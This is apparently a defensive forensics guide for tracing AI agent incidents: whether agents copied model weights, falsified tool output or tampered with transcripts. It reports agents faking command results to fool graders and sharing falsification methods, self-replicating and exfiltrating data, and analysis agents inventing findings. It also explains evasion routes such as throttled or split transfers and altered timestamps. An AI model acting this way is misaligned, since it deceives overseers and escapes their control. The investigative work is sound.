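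To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within roughly 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tended to come in clusters, so the test mostly measured accuracy where estimating was easy. METR also compared its estimates for 20 actions with exact times from OpenAI, and they were within a few minutes.

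Errors like these can change an investigation's conclusions. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. METR now thinks that either the entries were out of order, its estimate was far off, or there was no tampering.

An investigator can tell whether a folder appeared on Friday or Sunday even if the estimated times are off by a few minutes. But an error that small matters a great deal when the question is whether the folder appeared just before or just after a tool call, so the order of the entries and the shared identifiers are safer evidence there than the times.

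### Using AI to read transcripts

Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked as much as they could but say they had to rely heavily on the agents' judgement.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another, whose only job was to describe the evidence, made up several differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. An agent describing its own work can make the same kind of mistake.

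The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The one that summarised the "temporary diagnostics" case didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so it might also have tried to protect them. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

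The wording of a search greatly affected what it found. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified results. The investigators found them while following up on a later search, then added a search specifically for tampering. Estimates of how many agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts ranged from at least 20% to around 50%, depending on how strict the criteria were.

AI is still useful for finding relevant passages in a very large collection. The investigator should ask for the session and entry ID behind every claim, then read the original passage and the lines around it. For a single session like the one in the Monday morning example, having a person read the whole transcript would be quicker and safer.

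### When the results themselves are false

METR found that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of the July transcripts, or more than 7%. In one test, an agent's command should have printed "REAL" and then paused. Instead, the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST", and the command returned immediately. By the end of the period, agents could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran.

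This is more serious than an agent making a false statement. In the invented session, line 4 is persuasive because it appears to come from the copying program, not the agent. If the agent can control what appears there, line 4 is no better evidence than line 7. Even the request in line 3 might not be the command that ran.

All the cases METR found were tests and were easy to recognise. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI wasn't using one that did. METR saw no sign that they were trying to hide anything from human investigators in this way. The transcripts also showed the preparations, so an investigator who doubts a result can look earlier in the transcript for work on the harness or the tools that run commands. A result that doesn't fit its command or arrives much too quickly is also a warning sign.

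The true number is probably higher than 7%. For instance, the search missed falsified output in PHASEONE10841's transcript, which METR found separately. But 7% isn't a reasonable estimate for agents in general, because METR studied agents that had used a message board where others shared ways to falsify results. Many of these agents also had impossible tasks and a strong interest in cheating. A coding agent in an ordinary office doesn't have the same instructions or the same help from other agents.

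METR looked for more subtle falsification and for cases where agents had falsified many results to achieve a larger goal, and found neither. It also found no agent that had succeeded in changing earlier entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied or in deleting messages from the board. Many agents edited or deleted logs inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI had recorded them separately.

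The investigators couldn't rule out better tampering, since fully successful tampering might leave no trace. They considered it unlikely because they would have expected to see some attempts that were better than the crude tests but short of a perfect deletion. They also couldn't check what happened after 13 July. Agents had gained more control over OpenAI's systems by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy of the message board the next day. Agents could have altered the board in that time, although METR thought a significant change was unlikely.

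An ordinary OpenClaw installation may offer less protection than OpenAI's arrangement did. It keeps transcripts in the user's home folder, where an agent that runs commands with the user's permissions can normally edit files. Such an agent could rewrite a result in the transcript after it was recorded, without having to falsify it as it arrived.

### Did false output reach OpenAI's graders?

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day as METR's. The company acknowledged that models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating, but said that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Critics have called this claim false because METR found altered output in transcripts from OpenAI.

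Neither report describes an agent successfully changing an earlier entry in the main transcripts. METR's findings therefore support OpenAI's statement if it meant only that agents hadn't rewritten existing records. The statement can also be true of the benchmark's grader in a narrow sense, since METR understood that the grader didn't read transcripts.

If OpenAI's sentence is meant as a general statement about logs, however, it is hard to reconcile with what METR found. The false output was in the transcripts, and METR guessed that a grader checking how an agent had solved its task would have read that kind of transcript. OpenAI may have been referring to a separate set of logs, but it doesn't identify one. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't responsible for checking it, so its own report doesn't address the sentence directly.

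*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning. This lack of original material also makes the statement about logs hard to check. OpenAI could settle the matter by showing what its monitors received for each falsified result in the 96 transcripts. The statement is wrong if the monitors also received the false output. If they received the real output, OpenAI has a second record that other investigators should ask to see.

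## What do the filesystem and operating system show?

Linux records the owner, size and timestamps of every file, regardless of what the agent's transcript contains. With the right settings, it also records which program started which. An investigator can often use these records to find out when a second weights file appeared and which process wrote it. The records rarely show why the file was written, and an agent with administrator rights can alter many of them.

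### Inodes and the four timestamps

An inode is the record that a Linux filesystem keeps for each file. Debian's *inode(7)* manual page lists its contents, including the file's owner, permissions, size and timestamps. The file's name is stored separately, in a folder entry that connects it to an inode number, so one file can have several names. If two names on the same filesystem have the same inode number, they lead to the same file. Each filesystem numbers its own inodes, so matching numbers on two different disks don't show that the files are related.

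Linux keeps up to four times for a file:

- *Accessed*: when a program last read the contents.
- *Modified*: when a program last wrote to the contents.
- *Changed*: when anything in the inode last changed, including the owner or permissions. Writing to the file updates this time too.
- *Created*: when the filesystem created this inode.

The created time is easy to misread. If the company downloaded a model in September and somebody copied it in November, the copy's created time is in November. Some older tools also leave this time blank even when the disk has recorded it.

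The accessed time is the least reliable timestamp. By default, Linux updates it only if the existing value is at least a day old or no later than the modified or changed time (Thierry and Müller, 2022, *A systematic approach to understanding MACB timestamps on Unix-like systems*). If an inference server read the weights at 3 p.m., a program that copies them at 2 a.m. the next morning may leave the original's accessed time unchanged. Many inference servers also map the weights into memory instead of reading them in the usual way, which may not update the accessed time, according to Debian's manual. An old accessed time therefore doesn't show that nobody loaded the model.

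Linux takes file timestamps from a clock that advances in small steps. *Themis* (2026), which describes a tool for finding filesystem bugs, points out that two operations can receive the same timestamp. An investigator who needs the order of two events a few milliseconds apart has to find it in another record.

### What each way of copying leaves behind

Thierry and Müller tested common file operations on Linux, macOS and two other systems. They recorded the time before and after each operation, then read the timestamps. They left 1.1-second pauses around each operation so that they wouldn't mistake the effects of their own preparations for the operation's effects. The table combines their Linux results with the manuals for two copying programs, cp and rsync. "New" means the time of the operation, and "original" means the source file's time.

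| Operation | Inode | Accessed | Modified | Changed | Created | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy (`cp`) | New | New | New | New | New | The account that ran the copy owns the file |
| Copy with times preserved (`cp -p`) | New | Original | Original | New | New | Modified time is earlier than created time |
| rsync with times preserved (`rsync -t`) | New | New | Original | New | New | The file has a temporary name during the transfer |
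| Move within one filesystem | Same | Same | Same | New | Same | The old name is gone |
| Move to another filesystem | New | Original | Original | New | New | The original is gone |
| Hard link (`cp -l`) | Same | Same | Same | New | Same | The link count rises by one, with no extra space used |
| Copy-on-write clone | New | New | New | New | New | Two full-sized files, but almost no extra space used |

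A hard link is a second name for the same inode. A copy-on-write clone is a separate file that shares its data with the original until a program changes one of them. According to Arch Linux's *CP(1)*, the manual for cp, the program tries to make a clone by default and makes a standard copy if the filesystem doesn't support cloning. An engineer could therefore find two 54 GB files on a disk that has almost as much free space as it had before the copy.

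A modified time earlier than the created time is a common sign of a copy. *Exploratory Analysis of File System Metadata for Rapid Investigation of Security Incidents* (2020) notes that a new file starts with all its timestamps equal, so differences can help reveal where a file came from. But unpacking an archive or restoring a backup often produces the same pattern.

With a large file, the created time marks the start of the copy and the changed time usually marks the end. At 500 megabytes per second, copying 54 GB takes 108 seconds, so the two times should be nearly two minutes apart. A clone normally takes a second or less. Changing the file's permissions later also updates the changed time, so a gap of three days doesn't mean the copy took three days.

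According to Thierry and Müller's table, copying weights over an existing file updates its modified and changed times but not its created time. A file created in June could therefore contain a model copied there last night. rsync, however, normally writes a new file and then moves it into place, even when updating an old one, according to its manual, *rsync(1)*. The result has a new inode and a new created time.

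Deleted copies can leave a trace in the folder that held them, because creating or deleting a file updates the folder's modified time. If a folder changed at 03:00 but no file in it dates from then, a program may have deleted or renamed something.

### Which times can somebody set?

On Linux, a file's owner can set its accessed and modified times to any value, but the kernel then sets the changed time to the current time. No ordinary command can set the changed or created time to a chosen value, so they are better evidence. An administrator can still alter all four times by editing the disk directly, or can change the computer's clock before making the copy. If the agent had administrator rights, the investigator needs a record from another machine to confirm the times.

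On a Mac, users can also set the created time, so only the changed time has some protection. Thierry and Müller tested macOS 10.13.6 with the older HFS+ filesystem, which stores times only to the second. Moving a file within a disk didn't update its changed time, and moving it to another disk preserved its created time. They had not yet tested APFS, the filesystem current Macs use, so an investigator should repeat the operation on the version of macOS under investigation before relying on these results.

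The Windows copy command gives the new file the original's modified time, as *Timestamp Linux versus Windows* explains, while cp on Linux uses the time of copying. The created time is new, so it is normal on Windows for a file to appear to have been modified before it was created. NTFS, the usual Windows filesystem, also keeps two sets of times for each file. Ordinary programs can set the main one, but Windows normally maintains the other itself. A mismatch between the two sets can reveal an altered time, although renaming or moving a file can also cause one.

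Timestamps on removable drives need extra care because the FAT32 format, still common on small drives and memory cards, stores times in two-second steps without a time zone. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) examined FAT32 storage from a radio device that both Windows and Linux had written to. Windows had used local time and Linux had used UTC, so one deletion had two recorded times three hours apart, 21:55:36 and 00:55:36. FAT32 also can't hold a single file of four gibibytes or more, so model weights would usually need splitting first, but an agent's text files would fit easily.

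### How a permission change can duplicate the model

In a container, one harmless command can create a second copy of a 54 GB file. Containers share a single copy of each file in the read-only image layers, and programs read from that copy. When a program needs to change the file, Linux first copies it into that container's writable layer.

Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, the Linux documentation for this system, that changing a file's metadata is enough to trigger the copy, as is opening the file for writing, even if the program then writes nothing. Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver* adds that Linux copies the whole file, however large. A startup script that makes the agent's account the owner of the model could therefore duplicate all 54 GB. If four containers on a server run the script, they add 216 GB.

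The copy Linux makes before changing a file in a container looks suspicious from outside the container. Linux preserves the owner, permissions and modified time when it makes the copy, then applies the change. The new file has the same hash as the original, an old modified time and a recent created time, as it would if someone had run `cp -p`. Inside the container, only one file is visible because the new copy hides the one in the layer below.

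Renaming the model's folder can have the same effect. By default, Linux does not directly rename a folder that came from the image, so the usual move command copies everything in it instead.

The second file's location on the host indicates how it was created. Docker's older storage system keeps layers under `/var/lib/docker/overlay2`, while new installations of Docker Engine 29.0 and later use a different path. An engineer who finds the second file in a container's writable layer should look for a permission change, a rename or an attempted write before suspecting the agent. Docker's *Storage drivers* explains how to list the size of each container's writable layer with `docker ps -s`. A sudden increase of 54 GB strongly suggests that the file was copied into that layer.

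Two common arrangements prevent the duplication. Many teams keep weights in a volume, a folder outside the container's layers, where changing a file's permissions doesn't copy it. Linux has an option called metacopy, which copies only the metadata until a program opens the file for writing. With metacopy on, the upper layer may contain what looks like a second weights file but has no data in it.

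These layers can also preserve a file the agent deleted. When a program in a container deletes a file that came from the image, the original stays in the read-only layer, and the writable layer gains a marker, called a whiteout, that hides it. An investigator can recover the file and use the marker to help date the deletion.

### Is the file the model?

A file's name is poor evidence of its contents, but its size can narrow the possibilities. Most of a weights file consists of the model's parameters, so its size in bytes is roughly

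size ≈ N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits used for each. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 54 GB. The same model at 4 bits takes up at least 13.5 GB, and usually somewhat more because the file also stores scaling factors. A search for files of exactly 54 GB would miss it.

The start of a model file shows its format, even if someone has renamed the file. A safetensors file, the usual format on Hugging Face, begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists every tensor (a named array of numbers in the model) with its shape and number format. A GGUF file, common for running models on personal computers, begins with the letters "GGUF", followed by details such as the model's design. Investigators should read the header without loading the model, because some older PyTorch files can run code when a program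 loads them.

If the copy's SHA-256 hash matches the original's, the contents are the same for all practical purposes. An operator without its own inventory can often compare the hash with the one Hugging Face publishes for the file. If the hashes differ, the next comparison to make depends on what happened to the copy.

| What happened to the copy | What to compare instead of the file's hash |
|---|---|
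| A program compressed it | The hash after decompression |
| Somebody split it into more files, or joined them | The hash of each tensor |
| Somebody edited the notes in the header | The hash of each tensor |
| A program converted it to another format at the same precision | Tensor hashes, ignoring names; some converters also reorder the numbers |
| A program reduced its precision | The result of the same conversion on the original, or numerical similarity |
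| Somebody fine-tuned it | Numerical similarity, and which tensors stayed the same |
| A program encrypted it | Nothing in the contents; only size, times and process records help |

To hash individual tensors, the investigator uses the header to find where each one begins and ends, then hashes only those bytes. If the original is a single file and the suspected copy is split across twelve, every tensor hash should still match, even though none of the twelve file hashes will.

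Reducing a model's precision, called quantisation, rounds the numbers and so changes every affected tensor's hash. The simplest check is to quantise the original with the same program, version and settings, then compare the results. If the settings are unknown, the investigator can turn both tensors back into ordinary numbers and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

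Here a and b are the same tensor in the two models, written as long lists of numbers. A result of 1 means the lists are identical apart from scale. If rounding adds a random error about a tenth as large as the original numbers, the result is still about 0.995.

Two unrelated models score close to zero on their large tensors. If the numbers are independent and centred on zero, the score typically falls within about 1/√n of zero, where n is how many numbers the tensor contains. A tensor with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million numbers, so a typical chance score is around 0.0002. Investigators should ignore the small tensors that models use to rescale their internal values, because these values can all be close to 1 even in unrelated models, which would make the score misleadingly high.

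A high similarity shows that the two models share an ancestor, which isn't necessarily the operator's own copy. A fine-tuned version that another company published could also score close to 1. For the retrained models in Irregular's experiments, this comparison would show a link to the original model that can't be detected by comparing plain hashes.

### Which process wrote the file?

The inode records which account owns the file but not which program wrote it. To identify the program, the investigator needs logs from Linux's audit system, which records requests to the kernel only if they match rules that someone installed beforehand. The two most useful rules here record every program that starts and every file that a program creates or changes in the directories meant for models.

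A record of a program starting includes the time, the program's location, its process ID, its parent's process ID and the account it runs under. A related record gives the command's arguments. Linux also records a login ID, which identifies the account the user originally logged in to. This ID stays the same when the user switches to the administrator account, so it can distinguish two engineers who both worked as administrator.

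To reconstruct the process lineage, an investigator works backwards from the file:

1. Find the record of the file's creation and note the process ID.
2. Find the last time before this that a program started with that ID. Linux reuses process IDs, so an earlier match may belong to something else.
3. Take the parent's ID from that record and repeat the search until reaching a login, a scheduler or the service manager.

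If an OpenClaw tool call made the copy, the chain of parent processes might run from cp to a command shell to the OpenClaw gateway. If a backup made it, the chain might run from rsync to a script to the scheduler.

The chain can have gaps. If a process creates a child that keeps running the same program, the child gets its own ID, but the log has no record of a program starting. A rule that also records new processes fills this gap. The audit system can also drop records when the machine is very busy, although it normally reports how many it lost. A process in a container has one ID inside the container and another on the host. In the invented transcript of Friday's session, the background copy was process 4127, but if OpenClaw ran in a container, the host's audit log would show a different number. The time and command would then be a better way to match the transcript to the log.

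The login ID is normally empty for an agent that runs as a system service, because nobody logs in to start one, so the investigator has to rely on the service's account. If an engineer starts the harness from a terminal, the agent's commands carry the engineer's login ID. The recorded accounts then can't show whether the engineer or the agent ran cp, but the process lineage might, because only the agent's commands descend from the harness.

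Background processes often seem unconnected to the program that started them. An agent may open a shell, use it to start a long copy and let the shell exit. The kernel then gives the copy process a new parent, usually process 1, which on most Linux systems is the service manager. A process tree will then show cp directly beneath the service manager, as though the system had started it. This happens in normal use and is not a sign that the agent was hiding anything.

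The audit record from the moment cp started still contains the shell's ID. Without audit records, the investigator may be able to trace cp through its control group, but only while cp is still running. Linux uses control groups to keep a service's processes together, and a child process normally stays in its group after its parent exits. If cp's parent is now process 1 but cp is in the gateway's control group, it probably came from the gateway.

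Lineage has a more serious limit when a program has another service do the work. If an agent adds a job to the scheduler, the scheduler starts the job, so the chain ends at the scheduler instead of leading back to the agent. The investigator then has to find out who added the job.

Windows can record each new process, along with the account and parent process that started it, but only if an administrator has turned this on. A Mac's ordinary system log doesn't record every program start, so investigators often depend on security software that was already running.

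### Where restart arrangements live

If a process comes back after it stops, something started it again. The table lists the usual places to look for the cause on Linux, where cron is the traditional scheduler and systemd is the most common service manager.

| Arrangement | Location | How to date it | How to find the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job (cron) | `/etc/crontab`, `/etc/cron.d` and users' files under `/var/spool/cron` | Modified time for the last edit; cron's log for earlier ones | A user's file carries the account's name; for the others, use audit records |
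| Service or timer (systemd) | `/etc/systemd/system`, or `.config/systemd/user` in a home folder | Created time of the definition, and of the link that turns it on at startup | The owner of a user's file; the audit login ID for system-wide files |
| Login script | `.profile` or `.bashrc` in a home folder, and `/etc/profile.d` | Comparison with dated backups; modified time for the last edit | The audit record of the write |
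| Container restart policy | Docker's settings for the container | Docker's record of when it created the container, though the policy may be newer | The audit record of the Docker command |
| The agent's own schedule | OpenClaw's job list and HEARTBEAT.md | The tool call that made the entry | The session that contains the tool call |

File ownership is only a starting point for identifying the account that wrote a file. Administrators own every system-wide service file, and an administrator can transfer a file to another account. The audit record of the write is better evidence because it includes the process and the login ID.

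Login scripts are the hardest to put a date on. They usually existed long before the incident, and a single added line can start a program every time the user logs in. The modified time records only the latest edit, which may not be the one that added the line. The created time can also mislead, because some text editors replace the file when they save it. In Thierry and Müller's tests, Emacs and gedit did this, while Nano and Visual Studio Code wrote into the existing file. If a user fixes a typo in Emacs, a three-year-old script will appear to have been created that day. Comparing the script with last week's backup, if there is one, will show which lines are new.

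systemd enables a service to start automatically by adding a link to its definition in another folder. The link has its own creation time, which can show that a service a developer installed in March was not enabled until Monday. The system's log of service starts will show whether the service ever ran.

According to Gruber and Hilgert, jobs in OpenClaw's list can be scheduled for a single time, at a fixed interval, or on a repeating pattern with an optional time zone. An investigator should trace each job back to the session that created it, since a user may have requested the job weeks earlier.

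On a Mac, most of these arrangements are in folders called LaunchAgents and LaunchDaemons. On Windows, they include the Task Scheduler, the list of services and certain "Run" entries in the registry, which stores system settings. A scheduled task's definition often includes its author and registration date. Registry entries are harder to date because Windows keeps only one timestamp for each group of values and updates it when any of them changes.

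### Comparing the disk before and after an action

Sometimes an investigator knows what is on the disk but not which action would have put it there. Differential analysis, which Gruber and Hilgert used on OpenClaw, tests a single known action by comparing disk images from before and after it.

Gruber and Hilgert describe the process as a series of states, in which each action moves the machine from one state to the next. The difference between the images from before and after an action contains its traces. Their software reported five kinds of change: creation, deletion, renaming, new contents and new timestamps. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

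An operator can use the same method to compare explanations. In the Monday morning example, the engineer could clone the machine, run the backup job on the clone and list the changes, then restore the clone and do the same with the copying command from Friday's transcript. If the backup's files belong to the administrator and the command's files belong to the agent's account, the ownership of the real folder is useful evidence of which one created it. If both leave the same traces, the engineer can't tell from the folder and needs process records.

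It also helps to save images before and after an idle period. Changes between them are mostly background noise, so any that also appear after the action deserve less weight. The clone must have no access to the network or to working credentials, or the test could start a real second agent.

The engineer should test the exact command, because an agent given the same request again may choose a different tool. Gruber and Hilgert worked with only one operating system and one version of OpenClaw, and they warn that its code was changing quickly, so an investigator should repeat the test with the versions running during the incident.

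### A second 54 GB file at 02:14

In this invented case, a company runs an OpenClaw agent on a Linux server set to UTC. The server holds a 27-billion-parameter model in one 54 GB file, in the folder `/models`. On the morning of Tuesday 10 November, an engineer finds a second 54 GB file in `/archive`, which is on another disk in the same server. The SHA-256 hashes match. The second file has these times:

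- Modified: 3 September, 11:20:31
- Created: 10 November, 02:14:06
- Changed: 10 November, 02:15:54

The modified time matches the original's, so something preserved it. The gap of 108 seconds fits a full copy at 500 megabytes per second, so this isn't a clone. It isn't a hard link either, because the two files are on different disks. The original is still in place, so nobody moved it. The remaining possibilities are cp, rsync or another program that preserves times. The accessed time might have helped to distinguish cp from rsync, but the engineer's hashing program changed that time when it read the file.

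File times can't take the engineer further than this. The next two timelines fit them equally well.

**If the backup made the copy**

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Schedule file's created and modified times | A nightly backup job for 02:00 |
| Monday 16:40:12 | Audit record | An editor, started from an engineer's login, saves the backup's folder list |
| Tuesday 02:00:01 | Cron log and audit records | Cron starts the backup script, which starts rsync |
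| 02:14:05 | Created time in `/archive` | A spreadsheet arrives |
| 02:14:06 | Audit record | rsync creates a file with a temporary name |
| 02:15:54 | Audit record and changed time | rsync gives the file its final name |
| 02:15:55 | Created time in `/archive` | A folder of training notes arrives |

The process lineage shows that cron started the backup script, which started rsync. The gateway does not appear in it. The files that arrived just before and after the weights also suggest that a program was working through a list. rsync took 14 minutes to reach the model because it had other folders to copy first, which explains why the schedule has no entry for 02:14.

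The engineer still has to explain why the file appeared on this night when the backup job has existed since January. Monday's edit explains the timing, because the new folder list includes `/models` and the copy of the list saved the previous night does not. The engineer also has to check which process started the editor. If the gateway had started it, the backup would have copied the file because of something the agent did. Here the chain of processes leads to an engineer's remote login, and the agent's account has no permission to change the list.

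Searching the audit log for the file's final name could miss the 02:14:06 record, because rsync was using a temporary name then. Searching by inode number finds both records.

**If the agent made the copy**

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:32:08 | Transcript and OpenClaw's job list | A tool call creates a daily job for 18:14, Pacific time |
| Tuesday 02:00:01 | Cron log | The backup starts |
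| 02:09:40 | Backup history | The backup ends; its folder list doesn't include `/models` |
| 02:14:00 | OpenClaw's run history | The agent's job starts in a separate session |
| 02:14:06 | Audit records | The gateway starts a shell, which starts `cp -p`; cp creates the file |
| 02:14:07 | Audit record | The shell exits |
| 02:15:54 | Changed time | cp restores the original's modified time and finishes |

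The file's contents and the three times are the same as before, but its owner is different. The administrator's rsync job had preserved the original owner. The agent's account isn't allowed to do that, so it owns this copy. If the agent ran as administrator, the owner would be the same in both cases.

Searching the schedules for "02:14" would find nothing, because the job list gives the time in California, where it was 18:14 on Monday. Someone who listed the running processes at 02:15 would have seen cp as a child of process 1, because the shell had already exited. The audit records connect cp to the shell and the shell to the gateway. Together with the run history and Monday's tool call, they show that the agent's scheduled session made the copy.

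Without audit rules, the evidence that the agent made the copy would be weaker. The owner and the run history would still suggest it was the agent, and the backup had already finished. But another program running under the same account could have made the copy at that moment, so the engineer would have to look for a matching tool call in the separate session's transcript.

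## Did anything leave the machine, and is a copy running?

The second 54 GB file never left its server. Copying a model to another machine usually means sending it over a network, and models are so large that the transfer takes a predictable minimum time. An investigator can calculate that time and check the network records for a matching transfer. Those records can't show whether the copy ever ran, so the investigator also needs to look for a loaded model, a server that answers requests, and credentials in use somewhere new.

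### How long a model takes to send

A file's minimum transfer time depends on its size and on the slowest connection along the route:

t = 8 × S / R

Here S is the size in bytes and R is the speed in bits per second. The 54 GB model, with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each, is 432 billion bits. Transferring it at one gigabit per second takes at least 432 seconds, or 7.2 minutes. A model with 122 billion parameters at 8 bits each is 122 GB and takes at least 16.3 minutes at the same speed.

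| What moves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files that define an OpenClaw agent | 50 kilobytes | 4 milliseconds | Under 1 millisecond | Under 1 millisecond |
| 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 seconds |
| The same model at 16 bits | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 43 seconds |
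| 122-billion-parameter model at 8 bits | 122 GB | 2 hours 43 minutes | 16.3 minutes | 98 seconds |
| The folder in the Monday morning example | 240 GB | 5 hours 20 minutes | 32 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

Real transfers take longer because packet headers and gaps use about 6% of an ordinary network's capacity. The 54 GB model therefore needs about 7.7 minutes, even if nothing else is using the connection. A hard disk that reads 100 megabytes per second would increase that to nine minutes. If an agent reports that it sent all 54 GB over a one-gigabit connection in two minutes, either the report is false or somebody had already shrunk the model.

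### Finding the transfer in flow records

A flow record is a router's or cloud platform's summary of a network connection. It lists the two addresses, how many packets and bytes passed between them, and the start and end times. It doesn't include the data itself, so it can show that 54 GB left a machine but not that the 54 GB was a model.

One long transfer often produces several flow records, because the equipment closes a record after a set time and starts another. The investigator has to add up their byte counts. These counts usually include packet headers, which add about 4%, so a complete copy of the 54 GB model would appear as roughly 56 GB.

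Some routers count only one packet in every thousand and multiply by a thousand to estimate the total. This works well for model weights. A 54 GB model fills about 37 million packets, so the router would count around 37,000 of them, and its estimate would typically be within 1% of the true total. An agent's 50 kilobytes of text fill about 35 packets, and the router would miss all of them about 97% of the time.

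In the invented session from Friday, the agent began copying the 240 GB folder to store-2 at 16:02:19. If the machines had a one-gigabit connection and the copy finished, the flow records should add up to about 249 GB and end at around 16:36. If the copy failed at 16:10, the records should add up to about 56 GB. A complete copy of a 54 GB model would also produce about 56 GB of traffic, so the engineer can't use the byte count alone to identify what was copied.

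Network equipment records only traffic that passes through it. A router at the edge of the company's network wouldn't record Friday's transfer, because both machines are inside the network. In the Palisade container tests, the agent and its target were on the same physical server, so even an internal router wouldn't have recorded traffic between them. Cloud platforms can usually record the traffic of each virtual machine. For containers that share a server, the investigator needs that server's records.

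### When someone compresses, slows or splits the transfer

Specialised software can losslessly compress a 16-bit model by up to about a third, which would bring 54 GB down to about 36 GB. It saves much less on 8-bit or 4-bit models, because those files contain less repetition. Reducing the precision to 4 bits saves more than compression does, so the investigator should look for any transfer above about 13 GB.

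Throttling means sending the data slowly on purpose. At 10 megabits per second, 54 GB takes 12 hours. Spread evenly over 30 days, the transfer averages about 0.17 megabits per second, which is less than a video call uses. A graph of network speed would show nothing unusual, but the total sent to that destination over the month would still be 54 GB.

Somebody could also split the model between destinations. If a hundred machines each received 540 MB, none of those transfers would stand out, but the original machine would still have sent 54 GB more than usual. An investigator should add up the traffic by destination and then for the whole machine, over several weeks if the records go back that far.

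Searching for model-sized transfers will miss smaller thefts. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset, according to OpenAI. They also downloaded a private 731 MB file. At one gigabit per second, the archive would take about an eighth of a second to send and the larger file about six seconds.

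noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an Italian security firm's account, reports that network flow logs ruled out bulk extraction from one of Hugging Face's internal databases. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that finding no bulk extraction in the logs doesn't mean nothing left. Flow records can set an upper limit on what passed through the connections they cover. If that limit is one gigabyte, the 54 GB model did not leave that way, but passwords and an agent's notes could have.

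### Copies that the original machine barely sends

An agent that uses a model through a provider's API can restart on another machine with its text files, its harness and a working API key. The new machine can download the harness from a public site, so the original machine may send only one short message.

A copy is easier to notice once it is running, because many harnesses send the whole conversation with every request. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes of text, so 500 such requests in a day would produce about 200 megabytes, or 4,000 times the size of the text files. This traffic comes from the new machine, not the original, so the operator's network records will include it only if the new machine is on that network. In that case, the investigator can look for a computer that has begun contacting an AI provider for no known reason.

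The original machine also sends no weights if the agent downloads them from a public site, as in some of the Palisade runs. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6. An investigator who suspects a particular target should check what that target received as well as what the original machine sent. Even then, the records may show no transfer of weights if the target already had the model in its download cache.

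A model that the operator has fine-tuned privately isn't on a public site, so if a suspected copy behaves like the private version, something must have come from the operator. It may have been only a file of a few hundred megabytes, because developers often store the results of fine-tuning separately from the rest of the model. An agent could send that file and download the rest from a public site.

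On a cloud platform, an agent with enough permissions could request a new machine built from a snapshot of the original machine's disk. The platform copies the data within its own storage, so the original machine's flow records show no large transfer. The platform's audit log should contain the request and the account that made it.

### Has a machine loaded the model?

GPU memory limits which models a machine can run at full speed. Air and colleagues ran Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model on one GPU with 80 GB of memory and the 122-billion-parameter model on two. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model would have needed 244 GB and would not have fitted. The smaller model needs 54 GB at that precision, which is too much for a machine with 24 GB of GPU memory, although some inference servers can keep part of a model in main memory and run it slowly.

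GPU memory use is a poor guide to which model is running. The Palisade experiments used the vLLM inference server, which by default reserves about nine-tenths of each GPU's memory, whatever the model's size. A 13.5 GB model and a 54 GB model would both appear to use about 72 GB of an 80 GB GPU. The server's startup log is more useful because it normally includes where the weights are stored and how much memory they take up.

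Power use helps show whether a model is processing anything. An H100 GPU that draws up to 700 watts under full load may draw around 100 while a loaded model waits for a request. Short bursts of power suggest that the server is answering requests, while steady high power for many hours is more typical of training. If a monitoring system saved these readings, the investigator can compare the times of the bursts with those of suspicious messages. Small models can run on an ordinary processor, so an idle GPU doesn't rule out a copy.

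An inference server also has to wait for requests on a numbered network port. The operating system can list the open ports and the process behind each one. vLLM normally uses port 8000 and Ollama, another common server, uses 11434, but anyone can change these numbers. The investigator should make the list on the suspected machine, because a scan from elsewhere won't show a server that accepts requests only from its own machine. A harness on that machine can still use such a server.

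### Testing whether it answers

An engineer who finds a server can send it a test prompt, preferably after saving the machine's memory and disconnecting the machine from other networks. The prompt should go straight to the inference server, because if it goes to a harness, the agent may treat it as an instruction and act on it.

To check whether a suspected copy is the same model, investigators can send the same twenty or so prompts to it and to a known copy, with random variation turned off in both. This is better than asking the model for its name, which proves little because models often give the wrong name and the server reports whatever name somebody chose when starting it. The answers may differ after a few sentences even if the weights are identical, because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently. Some servers also supply the probability of each possible next token, which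 allows a closer comparison. If the operator has fine-tuned the model, the prompts should include some that the public version answers differently.

To rule out a server that only forwards requests, the engineer can block the suspected machine's connections to the original and to any AI provider, then send another prompt. If the server still answers and the local GPU's power rises, the model is running there.

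Before calling the copy a replica, the investigator also needs evidence of a harness, such as a process connected to the server's port or a new transcript with tool calls.

### Credentials in two places

Records of where an agent's keys were used can reveal a copy that the operator can't find on the network. Cloud platforms, chat services and AI providers usually log the address and time of each login or request. A new address is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove there is a copy, because someone may have turned on a VPN or moved a laptop.

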